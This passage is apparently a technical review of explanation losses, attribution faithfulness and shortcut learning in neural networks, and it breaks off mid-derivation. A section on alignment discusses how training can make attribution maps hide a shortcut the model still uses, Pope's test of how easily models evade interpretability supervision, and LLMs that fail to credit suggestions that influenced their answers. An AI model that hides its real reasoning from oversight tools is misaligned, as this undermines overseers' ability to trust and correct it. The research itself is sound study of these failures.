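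Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement cannot measure faithfulness, because people who already understood the model would not need an explanation. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. The highlighting would help users make better decisions, although it has nothing to do with what the model used. A plausible but unfaithful explanation can also do serious harm, for instance if a judge trusts one for a prediction that someone will reoffend. They recommend treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, since every explanation simplifies the model.

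Out-of-distribution accuracy is the share of correct predictions on an out-of-distribution test. If x2 becomes independent of x1, model A is right half the time and model B is always right. Measuring it requires no map or annotation.

The table shows how the four quantities differ, assuming that the annotation is correct and that a model solves the task from the intended features if it does not use the shortcut.

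| Case | Reliance on the shortcut | Does the map show the shortcut? | Plausibility | Faithfulness | Accuracy when the shortcut fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed shortcut | High | Yes | Low | High | Low |
| Hidden shortcut | High | No | High | Low | Low |
| False alarm | Low | Yes | Low | Low | High |
| Intended features | Low | No | High | High | High |

Researchers usually use an explanation loss when a model's attribution map shows a shortcut, and they hope training will make the model use the intended features instead. But the loss would fall just as much if the model kept using the shortcut and the map stopped showing it. Plausibility is high in both cases, so researchers can distinguish them only by measuring the model's reliance on the shortcut or its accuracy on suitable data.

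### Two features that are always equal

Reliance is hardest to establish when two features always vary together in the data. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives a simple example. A model's output is f(x1, x2) = x1, so x2 has no effect on it. In the data, both features are 0 half of the time and both are 1 the other half. The problem is to decide how much credit x2 should receive when both are 1.

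They calculate the answer with Shapley values, which SHAP estimates. A Shapley value averages a feature's contribution over all the orders in which the features could become known. In the conditional version, learning that x2 is 1 before x1 is known also reveals that x1 is 1, so the expected output rises from 0.5 to 1. If x1 is already known, learning x2 adds nothing. The credit for x2 is the average of 0.5 and 0, or 0.25.

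The interventional version sets x2 to 1 but still draws x1 from its usual distribution. The expected output stays at 0.5, so x2 receives no credit. Janzing and colleagues prefer this version because it describes what happens when someone changes the model's inputs. The result is causal only with respect to the model, so changing the asthma entry in a patient's row shows how that entry affects the output, but not how asthma affects patients.

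The drawback is that the interventional version runs the model on inputs such as (0, 1), which never occur in the data. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the right choice depends on the purpose. In one experiment, they changed loan applicants' features to average values, starting with the features that had the highest attributions. The model's predicted risk of default fell much further when they followed the interventional ranking. In another, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The conditional version found more of the 40 because it spreads credit among correlated genes. But the conditional version also gave credit to body mass index in a mortality model that did not include that feature, which would mislead anyone trying to measure what the model relies on.

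The interventional version is therefore the right one for shortcuts. As in the worked example, accuracy on the data cannot distinguish a model that uses x1 from one that uses x2, but the input gradient can, because it measures how the output changes when x2 moves slightly and x1 stays fixed.

Relying on x2 can cause errors only if x1 and x2 stop being equal, which may happen when a model receives X-rays from a new hospital.

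### The argument and its three premises

Ross and colleagues put the argument in conditional form. If explanations faithfully describe a model's behaviour, then constraining them to match expert knowledge should bring the behaviour closer to that knowledge. They call a model right for the right reasons only if the rules it has learned generalise well and agree with what experts know. To get from a low explanation loss to such a model, the argument needs three premises:

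1. The attribution stays faithful while training optimises it.
2. Low attribution at the training points means low reliance on new inputs.
3. The annotation captures the right reasons.

The case for continued faithfulness is strongest for input gradients. Ross and colleagues describe these as necessarily faithful, since a gradient is a property of the function that makes the predictions and does not come from a separate explainer. Training cannot shrink the slope at a point without changing the function near that point. Slopes also have an exact connection with reliance. If feature i changes from a to b and the other features stay fixed, then

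change in output = ∫ₐᵇ ∂f/∂xᵢ dxᵢ.

For example, if the size of the slope never exceeds 0.01 between −1 and 1, moving the feature across that range changes the output by at most 0.02. Occlusion doesn't need this step, because its score is already a change in output.

The premise has to hold after training as well as before. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, therefore distinguish guided attributions, which the explanation loss fits, from non-guided attributions, which come from techniques outside the loss. They hold that better guided attributions are necessary but not sufficient evidence that the model has changed what it relies on.

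Another way to make attributions faithful is to build them into the model. According to *Aligned explanations in neural networks* (2026), an explanation is aligned only if the model produces a weight for each interpretable feature and computes its prediction from the weights and features with a simple function. A technique applied afterwards cannot recover an explanation that the model does not contain. Jacovi and Goldberg are more cautious and regard built-in interpretability as a claim that needs testing. For example, researchers considered attention inherently interpretable until later work cast doubt on its faithfulness.

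The premise about new inputs covers two situations. The bound by Pukdee and colleagues best supports it for new examples from the same source as the training data, as long as the class of models is not too flexible.

The integral shows that, for examples in which the shortcut has changed, the argument requires the slope to stay small all the way from the shortcut's old value to its new one. Varied training data makes this more likely. In Decoy MNIST, for example, the squares have ten different shades, so the penalty acts at ten places along the path from dark to light.

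The premise about annotations is easiest to defend when annotators mark only what is irrelevant. A radiologist can be sure that a metal token is not part of pneumonia without knowing every sign of the disease. Marking everything relevant requires more knowledge, and an omission can discourage the model from using good evidence. The definition by Ross and colleagues also combines expert knowledge with good generalisation, and these can conflict if experts do not yet recognise a reliable pattern.

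Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Where Not to Learn*, assume less, treating their annotated boxes as guidance that may be incomplete. Their method divides a picture into regions and adds them to a set one at a time, to find sets that preserve the prediction when everything else is hidden and lower the model's confidence when removed. If the top-ranked region lies outside the box, the loss reduces that region's score. For other regions outside the box, it penalises only the extra support they give the prediction. The paper also claims less than the argument concludes, since it reports better agreement between attributions and annotations but states that such overlap does not establish causal reliance.

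### What higher accuracy would have to show

The evidence that researchers usually offer for the argument is higher accuracy, preferably on out-of-distribution data. Ferreira and colleagues observe that earlier work on text credited such gains to greater reliance on the words people had marked, without carefully checking that reliance. Accuracy can rise for other reasons, for instance because a penalty on gradients makes the output smoother. A gain supports the argument much better if it meets four conditions:

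- It appears on data in which the shortcut no longer predicts the label.
- It disappears when random annotations replace the real ones. Ying and colleagues include this control.
- It is larger than the gain from using the same annotations without an attribution loss. Chen, Sun and colleagues make this comparison with methods that, for example, paste the marked object onto a random background.
- Changing or removing the shortcut affects the model's output less than it did before.

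The 2017 experiment on the combined iris and breast cancer data met this last condition.

A lack of improvement in accuracy would not refute the claim that the model relies less on the shortcut. The model might stop using the shortcut without learning the intended feature, and its accuracy could then fall.

### Two directions of fit

An explanation loss changes a model to match a human explanation. Researchers have also tried the reverse with language models, changing the model's stated explanation to match what the model does.

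In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025) had two Llama models answer multiple-choice questions and write five explanations for each answer. They used an attribution technique to score how much each word of the question contributed to the answer and to each explanation. They measured self-consistency as the Spearman correlation between the answer's scores and each explanation's scores. They then fine-tuned the models to prefer the most consistent of the five explanations over the least consistent.

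Before fine-tuning, the larger model's self-consistency, measured as a correlation, averaged 0.18 on one set of commonsense questions, with averages of 0.05 for the worst explanations and 0.32 for the best. It was almost unrelated to correctness, at 0.186 for right answers and 0.182 for wrong ones. Fine-tuning improved self-consistency without reducing accuracy, and the gain carried over to other subject areas but not to other attribution techniques. High self-consistency means that the answer and the explanation depend on similar words, but what the explanation says about those words may still be false.

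Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, measure influence by removing information rather than by using attribution techniques. When a user suggests an answer and the model gives it, the researchers ask the same question four times without the suggestion. The suggestion counts as influential if the model gives that answer at most once, and as non-influential if it does so at least three times. They exclude cases where it does so twice. The suggestion also counts as non-influential if the model's first answer differs from it.

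A model can fail to mention a suggestion that influenced its answer, which resembles a hidden shortcut, or credit one that didn't, which resembles a false alarm. Nine of eleven leading models credited influential suggestions in only 1–31% of cases. GPT-5.5 credited them in 55% of cases, but also credited 23% of the suggestions that had no influence.

The training method, CREDIT, keeps each response's reasoning and answer and rewrites only a final line that names the information the model relied on. Zhou and colleagues score this line with balanced accuracy, which weights influential and non-influential cases equally and is 0.50 for guessing. CREDIT raised the score of the open model Qwen3-8B from 0.49 to 0.86. Training with shuffled labels left the score at chance, so the gain came from the information about influence, not from practice with the format. Training the model to acknowledge suggestions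 within its reasoning raised the reasoning's score to 0.74, but the final line's score stayed at 0.50.

Neither method aims to change which evidence the model uses for its answers. If either worked perfectly on a model that diagnoses pneumonia from the hospital tag, the model's explanations would reveal this shortcut, but the model would still use it. An explanation loss is meant to remove the shortcut.

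### Why alignment researchers took an interest

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. In a 2022 roundup of papers for the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, Quintin Pope noted that many alignment proposals include a step that guides training with interpretability methods, which are used to find out how a network reaches its outputs. The proposals usually assume tools that track a network's internal computations, but at the time those tools could not be used to supervise a whole training run. Attribution maps could be used this way, so Pope saw explanation losses as a way to practise shaping what a model learns with imperfect tools that the model might exploit.

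Pope also suggested training models to conform to their own attribution maps, for instance by requiring that changes to low-scoring parts of an input have little effect on the output. This would directly support the premise that the attributions are faithful, instead of assuming it.

Pope proposed a test of how easily training can evade a given attribution technique. The test marks every useful feature as irrelevant and raises the penalty until the attributions on those features are very low. If the model still classifies accurately, it must be using features that the technique no longer shows.

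## Whether a fitted attribution still shows what the model uses

The argument's first premise is that an attribution stays faithful while training optimises it. This requires the attribution to be reasonably faithful before training starts. Researchers have tested this initial faithfulness by planting shortcuts in training data and checking whether the attribution maps reveal them.

### Maps of models trained without an explanation loss

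Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, imagine an engineer who receives a model that detects arthritis in knee X-rays by reading a hospital tag. They investigate whether explanations would show her that the model is defective when she doesn't know that the tag matters.

They trained models on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, after adding a shortcut to one class. For example, one task was to classify hand X-rays by bone age, and every pre-puberty image carried the tag "MGH". Other shortcuts were stripes and a blurred background. To confirm that a model relied on its shortcut, they added the shortcut to images that the model had assigned to other classes and counted how often the prediction switched. They counted a model as relying on the shortcut if more than 85% of these predictions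 switched, and as normal if fewer than 10% did.

The table shows how similar pairs of maps look for the hand X-rays with tags. Adebayo and colleagues treat scores of 0.2–0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5–0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. SmoothGrad averages the input gradient over noisy copies of the image, and guided backpropagation is a variant of the input gradient that drops negative signals.

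| Maps compared | Input gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut model on tagged images, and a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal model on tagged images, and a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Shortcut model and normal model on untagged images | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The maps highlight the tag when the model uses it, but also when the model ignores it. On the dog photographs, the input gradients of the normal model resembled the tag slightly more (0.76) than those of the model that relied on it (0.71). None of the techniques reliably revealed the blurred background, even to someone looking for it.

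The last row simulates a user who doesn't suspect the tag and looks only at ordinary images. Three of the four techniques gave rather different maps for the two models, so a careful user with both models might notice a difference. But the engineer has only one model, and a map of an untagged image cannot highlight a tag. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), for example, a network trained on pictures with an added patch often mistook sheep without the patch for cows. Grad-CAM could not show why, because the patch was missing from the pictures it explained.

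Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The answers ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table gives the median rating of a classifier that relied on a shortcut.

| Shown to participants | Not told about possible shortcuts | Told about possible shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
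| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 3 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |

The maps made people more doubtful of the classifier, but not enough to reject it. The only participants who rejected it were those who knew about possible shortcuts and saw concept scores, which measure how strongly the prediction depends on a pattern the user names in advance.

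The false alarms have since appeared in a simpler experiment. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs. A translucent watermark was on 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures in the first version, on half of each in the second, and on none in the third. The network trained on the first version had learned to use the watermark as a shortcut, as shown by its AUC falling from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark stopped predicting the label.

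Five attribution methods highlighted the watermark in all three networks, including the one trained on images without it. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained more than 45% of the variation in the importance assigned to its area. Whether the watermark had predicted the class during training explained at most 3%. The maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use a trained model.

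These maps may still be faithful. The network trained without watermarks did slightly worse when half the test pictures had one (an AUC of 0.87 instead of 0.90), so the watermark affected its output. But a highlighted watermark is poor evidence that a network has learned to use it as a clue to the class.

*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) planted word shortcuts in text and tested different configurations of four popular attribution methods. Some configurations that earlier work had dismissed were better at finding the shortcuts than the recommended ones, so reputation is not a reliable basis for choosing an attribution method either.

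These problems affect explanation losses less than they affect the engineer, because nobody has to discover the shortcut if annotators mark the relevant features without looking at any map. But methods in which people inspect a trained model's maps to choose what to penalise, such as Bekkemoen and Langseth's, can miss a shortcut or penalise a feature that the model hardly uses.

### Fitting one attribution and checking the others

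The 2024 study by Ferreira and colleagues is the most detailed test of what happens to attributions during guided training. They trained the language model BigBird-RoBERTa to classify 6,920 short film reviews as positive or negative. The human rationales came from existing sentiment labels for the phrases in each review. The explanation loss was the mean absolute error between the rationale and one of three guided attributions: top-layer attention, attention rollout, or input times gradient. They trained each version with 15 random seeds.

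Top-layer attention is a local attribution, because it describes a single layer. Rollout and input times gradient are global, since their scores depend on computations throughout the network. Ferreira and colleagues also scored every model with two global techniques that take too much time or memory to use in training:

- ALTI estimates how much each token contributes to the output of each attention step, using the vectors as well as the attention weights, and then combines the layers in a similar way to rollout.
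- DecompX splits every vector in the network into the parts that came from each input token and carries the split through all the layers. One version continues through the final classification step.

ALTI and DecompX both did better than the three guided attributions in tests of sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Ferreira and colleagues report these tests only for the ordinarily trained model, so using ALTI and DecompX to judge the guided models means assuming that both methods remain faithful after guided training.

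Their main measure of plausibility is an AUC for ranking the rationale words above the others, on a scale from 0 to 100. Under ordinary training, top-layer attention scored 35.6 and rollout scored 27.9, both below the 50 expected from random scores. Input times gradient scored 50.7.

The table shows how guidance changed the maps and the classification. F1, the classification measure used earlier for photographs, is averaged here over the two classes. The last column averages the results on long film reviews, IMDb, Yelp and Amazon. "Joint" is the usual method of adding the two losses. The constrained version is explained below.

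| Training | Plausibility of the guided map | ALTI | DecompX with classification step | F1, same source | F1, other sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | 59.0 | 58.5 | 94.4 | 90.1 |
| Joint, top-layer attention | 78.6 | 64.5 | 58.4 | 94.3 | 91.0 |
| Joint, rollout | 28.7 | 60.2 | 58.6 | 94.1 | 90.9 |
| Joint, input times gradient | 53.8 | 61.7 | 58.0 | 94.1 | 90.4 |
| Constrained, top-layer attention | 87.6 | 68.3 | 57.6 | 94.5 | 89.8 |
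| Constrained, rollout | 89.1 | 87.9 | 76.9 | 91.1 | 88.1 |
| Constrained, input times gradient | 81.5 | 74.8 | 61.3 | 91.6 | 82.0 |

Joint training on top-layer attention raised the plausibility of that attention from 35.6 to 78.6. But the DecompX score did not change, and ALTI rose by only 5.5 points. Part of that rise probably comes from the top layer itself, which ALTI includes. The improvement in the guided map therefore does not by itself show that the model learned to rely on the words people had marked.

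Two further results support this reading. Ferreira and colleagues measured plausibility layer by layer and found that guidance had changed it only in the top layer. They also compared how each technique ranked the words of the same review in different models. For every technique except top-layer attention, the rankings from a guided model and an ordinary one agreed about as well as those from two ordinary models with different seeds.

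### How one layer can satisfy the loss

The top layer of a transformer can put all its attention on the marked words and still receive information from all the others, because the lower layers have already mixed information between tokens.

Suppose a review contains the marked word "superb" and the name of a director whose films all happen to have positive reviews in the training data. Let r be the evidence from "superb" and c the evidence from the name. For simplicity, each token carries a single number, and the lower layer gives both positions the same mixture, 0.25r + 0.75c. The table shows the network before and after guidance, with rollout calculated without the identity matrices.

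| | Before guidance | After guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Value at both positions after the lower layer | 0.25r + 0.75c | 0.25r + 0.75c |
| Top-layer attention to "superb" | 0.2 | 1 |
| Top-layer attention to the name | 0.8 | 0 |
| Final score | 0.25r + 0.75c | 0.25r + 0.75c |
| Rollout for "superb" | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Rollout for the name | 0.75 | 0.75 |

After guidance, the top-layer map matches the annotation perfectly, so the explanation loss is 0. But the lower layer computes exactly what it did before, and the name still has three times the influence of "superb", which is the hidden shortcut described in the previous section.

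A loss on rollout could not fall in this way. To lower it, training would have to change how the lower layer mixes the tokens, which would also change the score unless the information took another route through the network. Ferreira and colleagues make the same point with derivatives. The gradient of a rollout loss has a term for each lower layer's attention that the gradient of a loss on the top layer alone lacks.

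### Why joint training left the global maps unchanged

Joint training on rollout or input times gradient hardly affected even the guided map. Ferreira and colleagues found the reason by training models on the explanation loss alone to see how low it could go. For rollout, the loss could fall to 0.032, but joint training only reduced it to 0.064. For top-layer attention, joint training reached 0.040, much closer to the minimum of 0.030.

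They had chosen the training settings, including λ, for the lowest classification loss, which favours models that leave the explanation loss high when the two conflict. When they raised λ to as much as 100, the explanation loss approached its minimum, but the cross-entropy rose. It rose less with top-layer attention than with rollout, as one would expect if top-layer attention can be fitted to the rationale without changing the rest of the computation.

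This conflict is a difficulty for the method, because if the rationales contain what a classifier needs to know, learning to use them should help it classify, or at least do no harm. Ferreira and colleagues found no such synergy between the two losses.

### Forcing the explanation loss to be low

To see what happens when the guided map really does match the rationale, Ferreira and colleagues replaced the weighted sum with a constraint:

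minimise the classification loss, subject to explanation loss ≤ b.

The limit b on the explanation loss was based on the models trained on that loss alone. For validation data, b was the average minimum those models reached, and for training data it was about 1.5 times their average minimum. Training then adjusts the weight on the explanation loss automatically, increasing it while the loss is above b.

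Guiding rollout did change the non-guided maps. The DecompX score rose from 58.5 to 76.9 with the classification step and from 57.5 to 81.3 without it, and plausibility improved in every layer. This is good evidence that the model relied more on the marked words. But F1 fell from 94.4 to 91.1 on reviews from the same source and also fell on all four other sources.

Constraining top-layer attention raised its plausibility to 87.6, but the DecompX scores fell slightly and F1 on reviews from the same source stayed at the ordinary level. A stricter constraint therefore does not fix a guided attribution that covers only one layer. The experiment resembles the test Pope proposed for how easily training can evade an attribution. Constraining rollout lowered accuracy on familiar reviews, while constraining top-layer attention did not, which suggests that rollout is much harder to evade.

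The changes also carried over only partly to other kinds of text. On 50 annotated Yelp reviews, constrained guidance raised the plausibility of rollout from 37.1 to 69.4 and of input times gradient, which was not guided, from 51.5 to 58.8. On long film reviews, the plausibility of input times gradient rose only from 58.1 to 59.3.

### Better out-of-distribution results without more reliance on marked words

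Joint training improved average F1 on reviews from other sources. With top-layer attention, F1 rose from 91.0 to 93.1 on the long film reviews and by less than a point on the other three sources. The improvement came mostly from fewer bad runs. On the long film reviews, the standard deviation across seeds fell from 4.4 to 2.4 points. Ferreira and colleagues suggest that one merit of the method is that it less often produces a model that generalises poorly.

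Ferreira and colleagues do not credit this gain to greater reliance on the marked words, because the non-guided maps show almost no increase in that reliance under joint training, and the constrained models that clearly did rely more on those words generalised worse. Across individual models, plausibility did not predict F1 on other sources, whether they measured plausibility on familiar or new reviews.

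The constrained results don't prove that relying on marked words is harmful. A rationale may leave out words that the model needs, and a limit near the lowest possible explanation loss lets the model use hardly any of those words. A smaller shift towards the marked words might help, and Ferreira and colleagues leave open how large a shift is desirable. Unstable training also partly explains the poor average for constrained input times gradient, since its F1 on the long film reviews had a standard deviation of 15 points.

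Ferreira and colleagues tested only one model on one task, although they think other tasks are unlikely to behave differently. Later work found that the effect on accuracy, at least, depends on both the model and the task. In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) fitted the last layer's attention to rationales in four language models on 14 tasks. Average F1 improved on six to eight tasks, depending on the model. Five of BERT's six improvements were consistent across repeated runs, but none of GPT-Neo's six were.

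The largest highlighted gain came when BERT had to recognise arguments about topics absent from its training data. Its F1 was 1.14 times that of ordinary training, compared with 1.01 times on familiar topics. Because the loss again covered only one layer, such a gain is not evidence that the model relied more on the rationale.

### Checking a guided model

After guided training, researchers should score the model with attributions that the loss did not fit, preferably ones that work differently from the guided attribution. Scoring several models trained without the loss, each from a different random seed, shows how much of a change is due to the seed. If only the guided attribution has changed, the loss has probably not changed what the model relies on.

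The second part of the check is to change the inputs, because other attributions are still indirect evidence and closely related ones may share a weakness. In the review example, swapping the director's name for another would change the score by the same amount before and after guidance, even though the top-layer map had become perfect. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) applied six attribution methods to guided image models, and they note that explanation maps can in general be altered without a proportional change in a model's behaviour.

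Work on hate speech shows why both parts are needed. In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025) fitted one of BERT's attention heads to the words that annotators had highlighted. The table compares the fitted model's attention with that of an ordinary BERT classifier. Overlap measures agreement with the highlighted words on a scale from 0 to 1.

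| | Ordinary BERT | Guided head |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap with human rationales (higher is better) | 0.130 | 0.539 |
| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 0.447 | 0.417 |
| Sufficiency (lower is better) | 0.057 | −0.013 |
| Accuracy | 0.690 | 0.696 |

The overlap with human rationales quadrupled, but removing the highlighted words affected the guided model's confidence slightly less than the ordinary model's. The difference in this measure, comprehensiveness, is small given its standard deviation of 0.019 across runs. Sufficiency improved, so the highlighted words alone were enough for a confident prediction. Of the two measures, only sufficiency supports Eilertsen and colleagues' description of the guided explanations as more faithful.

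They also report that the choice of which head to guide, and in which layer from 6 to 11, made little difference to either the explanations or the classification. If almost any head can learn to match the annotation without affecting the predictions, the classifier probably doesn't depend much on the guided head.

Comprehensiveness has another weakness in this comparison, because it removes the words that each model's own map ranks highest. Removing the same annotated words from both models' inputs would better test whether guidance increased reliance on the human rationale.

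Kamp and colleagues warn that removing words often leaves incomplete and ungrammatical sentences, on which a model may behave irregularly. They also found that sufficiency partly measures how the words outside the rationale interfere with it. In one of their examples, a model was more confident that a review was positive when given only "the greatest family-oriented" than when given the whole text. Comparing with an ordinary model on the same altered inputs removes some of this uncertainty, and replacing one name with another keeps the sentence natural.

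### Building the explanation into the prediction

*Aligned explanations in neural networks* argues for explanations that are built into the model. Its argument leads to a more basic objection, that a gradient is only a by-product of the computation. If so, fitting the gradient to human annotations would improve an explanation that played no part in producing the prediction.

The paper's alternative is a PiNet (pointwise-interpretable network), which calculates

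score = a + b × Σ coefficientᵢ × pixelᵢ.

A neural network takes the whole image as input and produces a coefficient for every pixel, so the coefficients change from image to image. The score is then a sum of the pixels weighted by these coefficients, as in a linear model. The coefficients also serve as the attribution map, so the score is always computed through the map.

This design took roughly twice as long to train as an ordinary network. It also needs features that people can interpret individually and a suitable decoder, the part of the network that turns its internal patterns into coefficients. In a test of finding triangles in simple drawings, a PiNet with an unsuitable decoder classified the drawings accurately, but its maps located the triangles hardly better than chance. Its coefficients produced the prediction but gave no useful information about what the network had recognised.

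A PiNet can also use a shortcut that its map does not show. *Aligned explanations in neural networks* acknowledges that the features a map highlights can differ from those that determine the coefficients. In an X-ray, for example, the coefficient of a lung pixel could depend on the hospital tag, so the map would highlight the lung even though the tag determined the diagnosis. One test is to multiply the image by its coefficients, which darkens the areas the map marks as unimportant, and run the network again. If the tag determined the lung coefficients, they should change when the tag is gone. An extra loss can penalise such changes during training.

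Annotations are still useful when a model's explanations are built in. In the triangle test, adding an explanation loss with 25 annotated maps (3% of the training examples) made the coefficients much more accurate without reducing classification accuracy.

The rollout results partly answer the objection. They show that fitting a global attribution can change what a transformer relies on without changing its architecture, because a loss that covers many layers is harder to satisfy superficially. In that experiment, F1 fell by about three points.

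Being global is not enough, though. Input times gradient also passes through every layer, but constraining it raised the DecompX score only from 58.5 to 61.3, compared with 76.9 for rollout. This may be because training can reduce the gradient at a single input while larger changes to the same word still affect the prediction.

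## Whether a constraint at the training points holds elsewhere

An explanation loss lowers a shortcut's attribution at the training points. The argument for the method also depends on the model relying little on the shortcut in new inputs. The model may still rely on it there, even when the attribution is faithful, because new inputs may combine the shortcut with other features in ways that never occurred in training.

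### A shortcut whose gradient is zero in training

In the earlier two-model example, x1 belongs to the intended task, x2 is a shortcut, and the training points are (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Suppose that a network computes

logit = x1 + 2 × s(x2), with s(t) = (3t − t³)/2.

Since s(1) = 1 and s(−1) = −1, the logit is 3 at the positive training point and −3 at the negative one. The slope with respect to x2 is 3 × (1 − x2²), which is 0 at both points. The 2017 loss is therefore 0 for any λ₁, just as it would be for a network that ignored x2. But at the test point (1, −1) the logit is −1, so the network gives the wrong answer.

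The slope is accurate at the training points, but it is 0 only there. Between x2 = −1 and x2 = 1 it rises to 3, and its integral over that range is 4, so the logit falls by 4 when x2 changes from 1 to −1. Training examples with x2 near 0 would reveal the nonzero slope.

Integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 also detect the shortcut here. They average the slope along the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), which gives x2 a score of 2 and x1 a score of 1. But they can miss the shortcut in other functions, and occlusion misses it in some of those too. The table shows the score of x2 at (1, 1). Occlusion replaces x2 with 0, and all three models have a logit of 3 at (1, 1) and −3 at (−1, −1).

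| Model | Logit | Input gradient | Integrated gradients | Occlusion | Logit at (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curved | x1 + 2 × s(x2) | 0 | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| Squared difference | 3 × x1 − x1 × (x1 − x2)² | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Threshold | 3 × x1 − 4 × max(0, x1 − x2 − 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

Integrated gradients gives x2 zero attribution in the squared-difference model because the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) stays on the line x1 = x2, where the slope for x2 is 0. The threshold model has a unit that switches on only when x1 exceeds x2 by more than 1. Replacing x2 with 0 does not switch it on, but replacing x2 with −1 would, lowering the logit by 4.

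An attribution loss constrains a model only at the inputs used to compute the attribution. For the input gradient, these are the training points and their immediate surroundings. Integrated gradients and occlusion also use inputs a little further away. The examples prove that a model can satisfy the loss and still use the shortcut, but they don't prove that training will produce such a model.

### Why gradient penalties need a smooth model

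In *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, Heo, Piratla, Wicker and Weller (2023) trained a small network to classify points in a plane and marked the vertical position as irrelevant. With the 2017 loss from Ross and colleagues and no weight penalty, the decision boundary was nearly vertical at every training point but curved elsewhere, so moving a point up or down could still change its label. A weight penalty with a coefficient of 1 straightened the boundary, though Ross and colleagues had used a coefficient of 0.0001.

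To explain this, Heo and colleagues analyse a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions. Before seeing any data, it assumes that the function's values at two points x and x′ are correlated according to

k(x, x′) = exp(−(x1 − x1′)²/2θ₁² − (x2 − x2′)²/2θ₂²).

The length scales θ₁ and θ₂ set how slowly the function varies along each feature. Heo and colleagues treat them as unknown and give 1/θ₁² and 1/θ₂² the same distribution, with mean r. A small r means long length scales and a smooth function.

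Their first theorem covers gradient penalties. Suppose that the slope with respect to the shortcut x2 is exactly 0 at every training point. If x2 then changes by δ,

f(x1, x2 + δ) − f(x1, x2) ≥ 2δr × Θ(x1²x2⁶ + δx1²x2⁵),

where Θ stands for a quantity that grows at the same rate as the expression in brackets. The change in the output is at least proportional to r, so the only way to make it small is to make r small. In a deep network, researchers can't set the smoothness separately for each feature. A weight penalty that flattens the response to the shortcut also flattens the response to the relevant features, which can lower accuracy.

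This inequality suggests that smoothness matters, but it cannot be a literal guarantee. The proof relies on approximations, and its fitted function tends to 0 far from the data, while the bound grows with the sixth power of x2. Both can be true only if the constant hidden in Θ is negative, and then the bound sets no useful minimum. The experiment in the plane is more direct evidence that smoothness matters.

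Their second theorem covers robust training, which teaches a model to give the right answer when irrelevant features change:

size of f(x1, x2 + δ) − f(x1, x2) ≤ 2C × r × δ_max × f_max.

Here δ_max is the largest change in x2, f_max is the largest value of the function, and C is the furthest one may have to move along x2, from any possible input, to reach an input on which the model has a low loss. If r = 1, δ_max = 2 and f_max = 3, the limit is 1.2 for C = 0.1 and 0.12 for C = 0.01. Robust training that lowers C can therefore reduce the effect of the shortcut without making the model smoother. But the theorem assumes a value of C, and only experiments can show whether training achieves a small one.

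Heo and colleagues also analyse a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units. If the network's slopes for the irrelevant features are 0 at the training points, changing those features changes its output by an amount that grows with the sum of its squared weights and with the size of the feature change. In the threshold model, which is a simple case, the unit is off at both training points and contributes no slope there, but its weight of 4 determines how far the logit falls once the unit switches on. A weight penalty would shrink this weight and also the weight of 3 on the relevant feature.

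### Training on altered inputs

Heo and colleagues propose changing the irrelevant features directly and requiring the model to keep giving the right answer:

total loss = cross-entropy at x + μ × largest cross-entropy at x + A × ε.

As in the 2017 loss, A is 1 for irrelevant features and 0 for the others. The change ε can be at most κ for each feature, and μ is a weight. This method uses the same annotations as an explanation loss but doesn't use an attribution map.

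In the two-input example with κ = 2, x2 can move from 1 to −1. The threshold model's logit then falls to −1 and its cross-entropy loss rises from 0.05 to 1.31, while the model with the logit 3 × x1 keeps a loss of 0.05. The loss also rises to at least 1.31 for the curved and squared-difference models. With κ = 0.5, however, the threshold model's unit never switches on and its loss doesn't rise. Perturbation training therefore works only if the changes used in training are as large as those in the model's later inputs.

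Finding the largest cross-entropy exactly is usually impossible in a deep network, so Heo and colleagues try three approximations:

- The average version adds random noise to the irrelevant features and averages the loss.
- The worst-case version uses projected gradient descent. It moves the irrelevant features in the direction that raises the loss, keeps them within the limit κ, and repeats this seven times. It may miss the worst change.
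- The certified version uses interval bound propagation. It passes the whole range of allowed inputs through the network layer by layer, which gives a lowest and a highest possible logit for each class. The loss then combines the lowest logit for the correct class with the highest logits for the others.

For a model with the logit x1 + 2 × x2, the certified version with κ = 2 would convert a range of −1 to 3 for x2 into a range of −1 to 7 for the logit. These limits are guaranteed, but the ranges become too wide in large networks, so Heo and colleagues recommend this version only for networks with fewer than four layers.

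### Many irrelevant features

Perturbation training has trouble when the shortcut is spread over many features. Heo and colleagues show this for the average version with a linear model that predicts a number y. There are D irrelevant features, each exactly equal to y in the training data, and one relevant feature that equals y plus noise with variance 1/K. Training adds independent noise with variance 1 to each irrelevant feature. The fitted weights are

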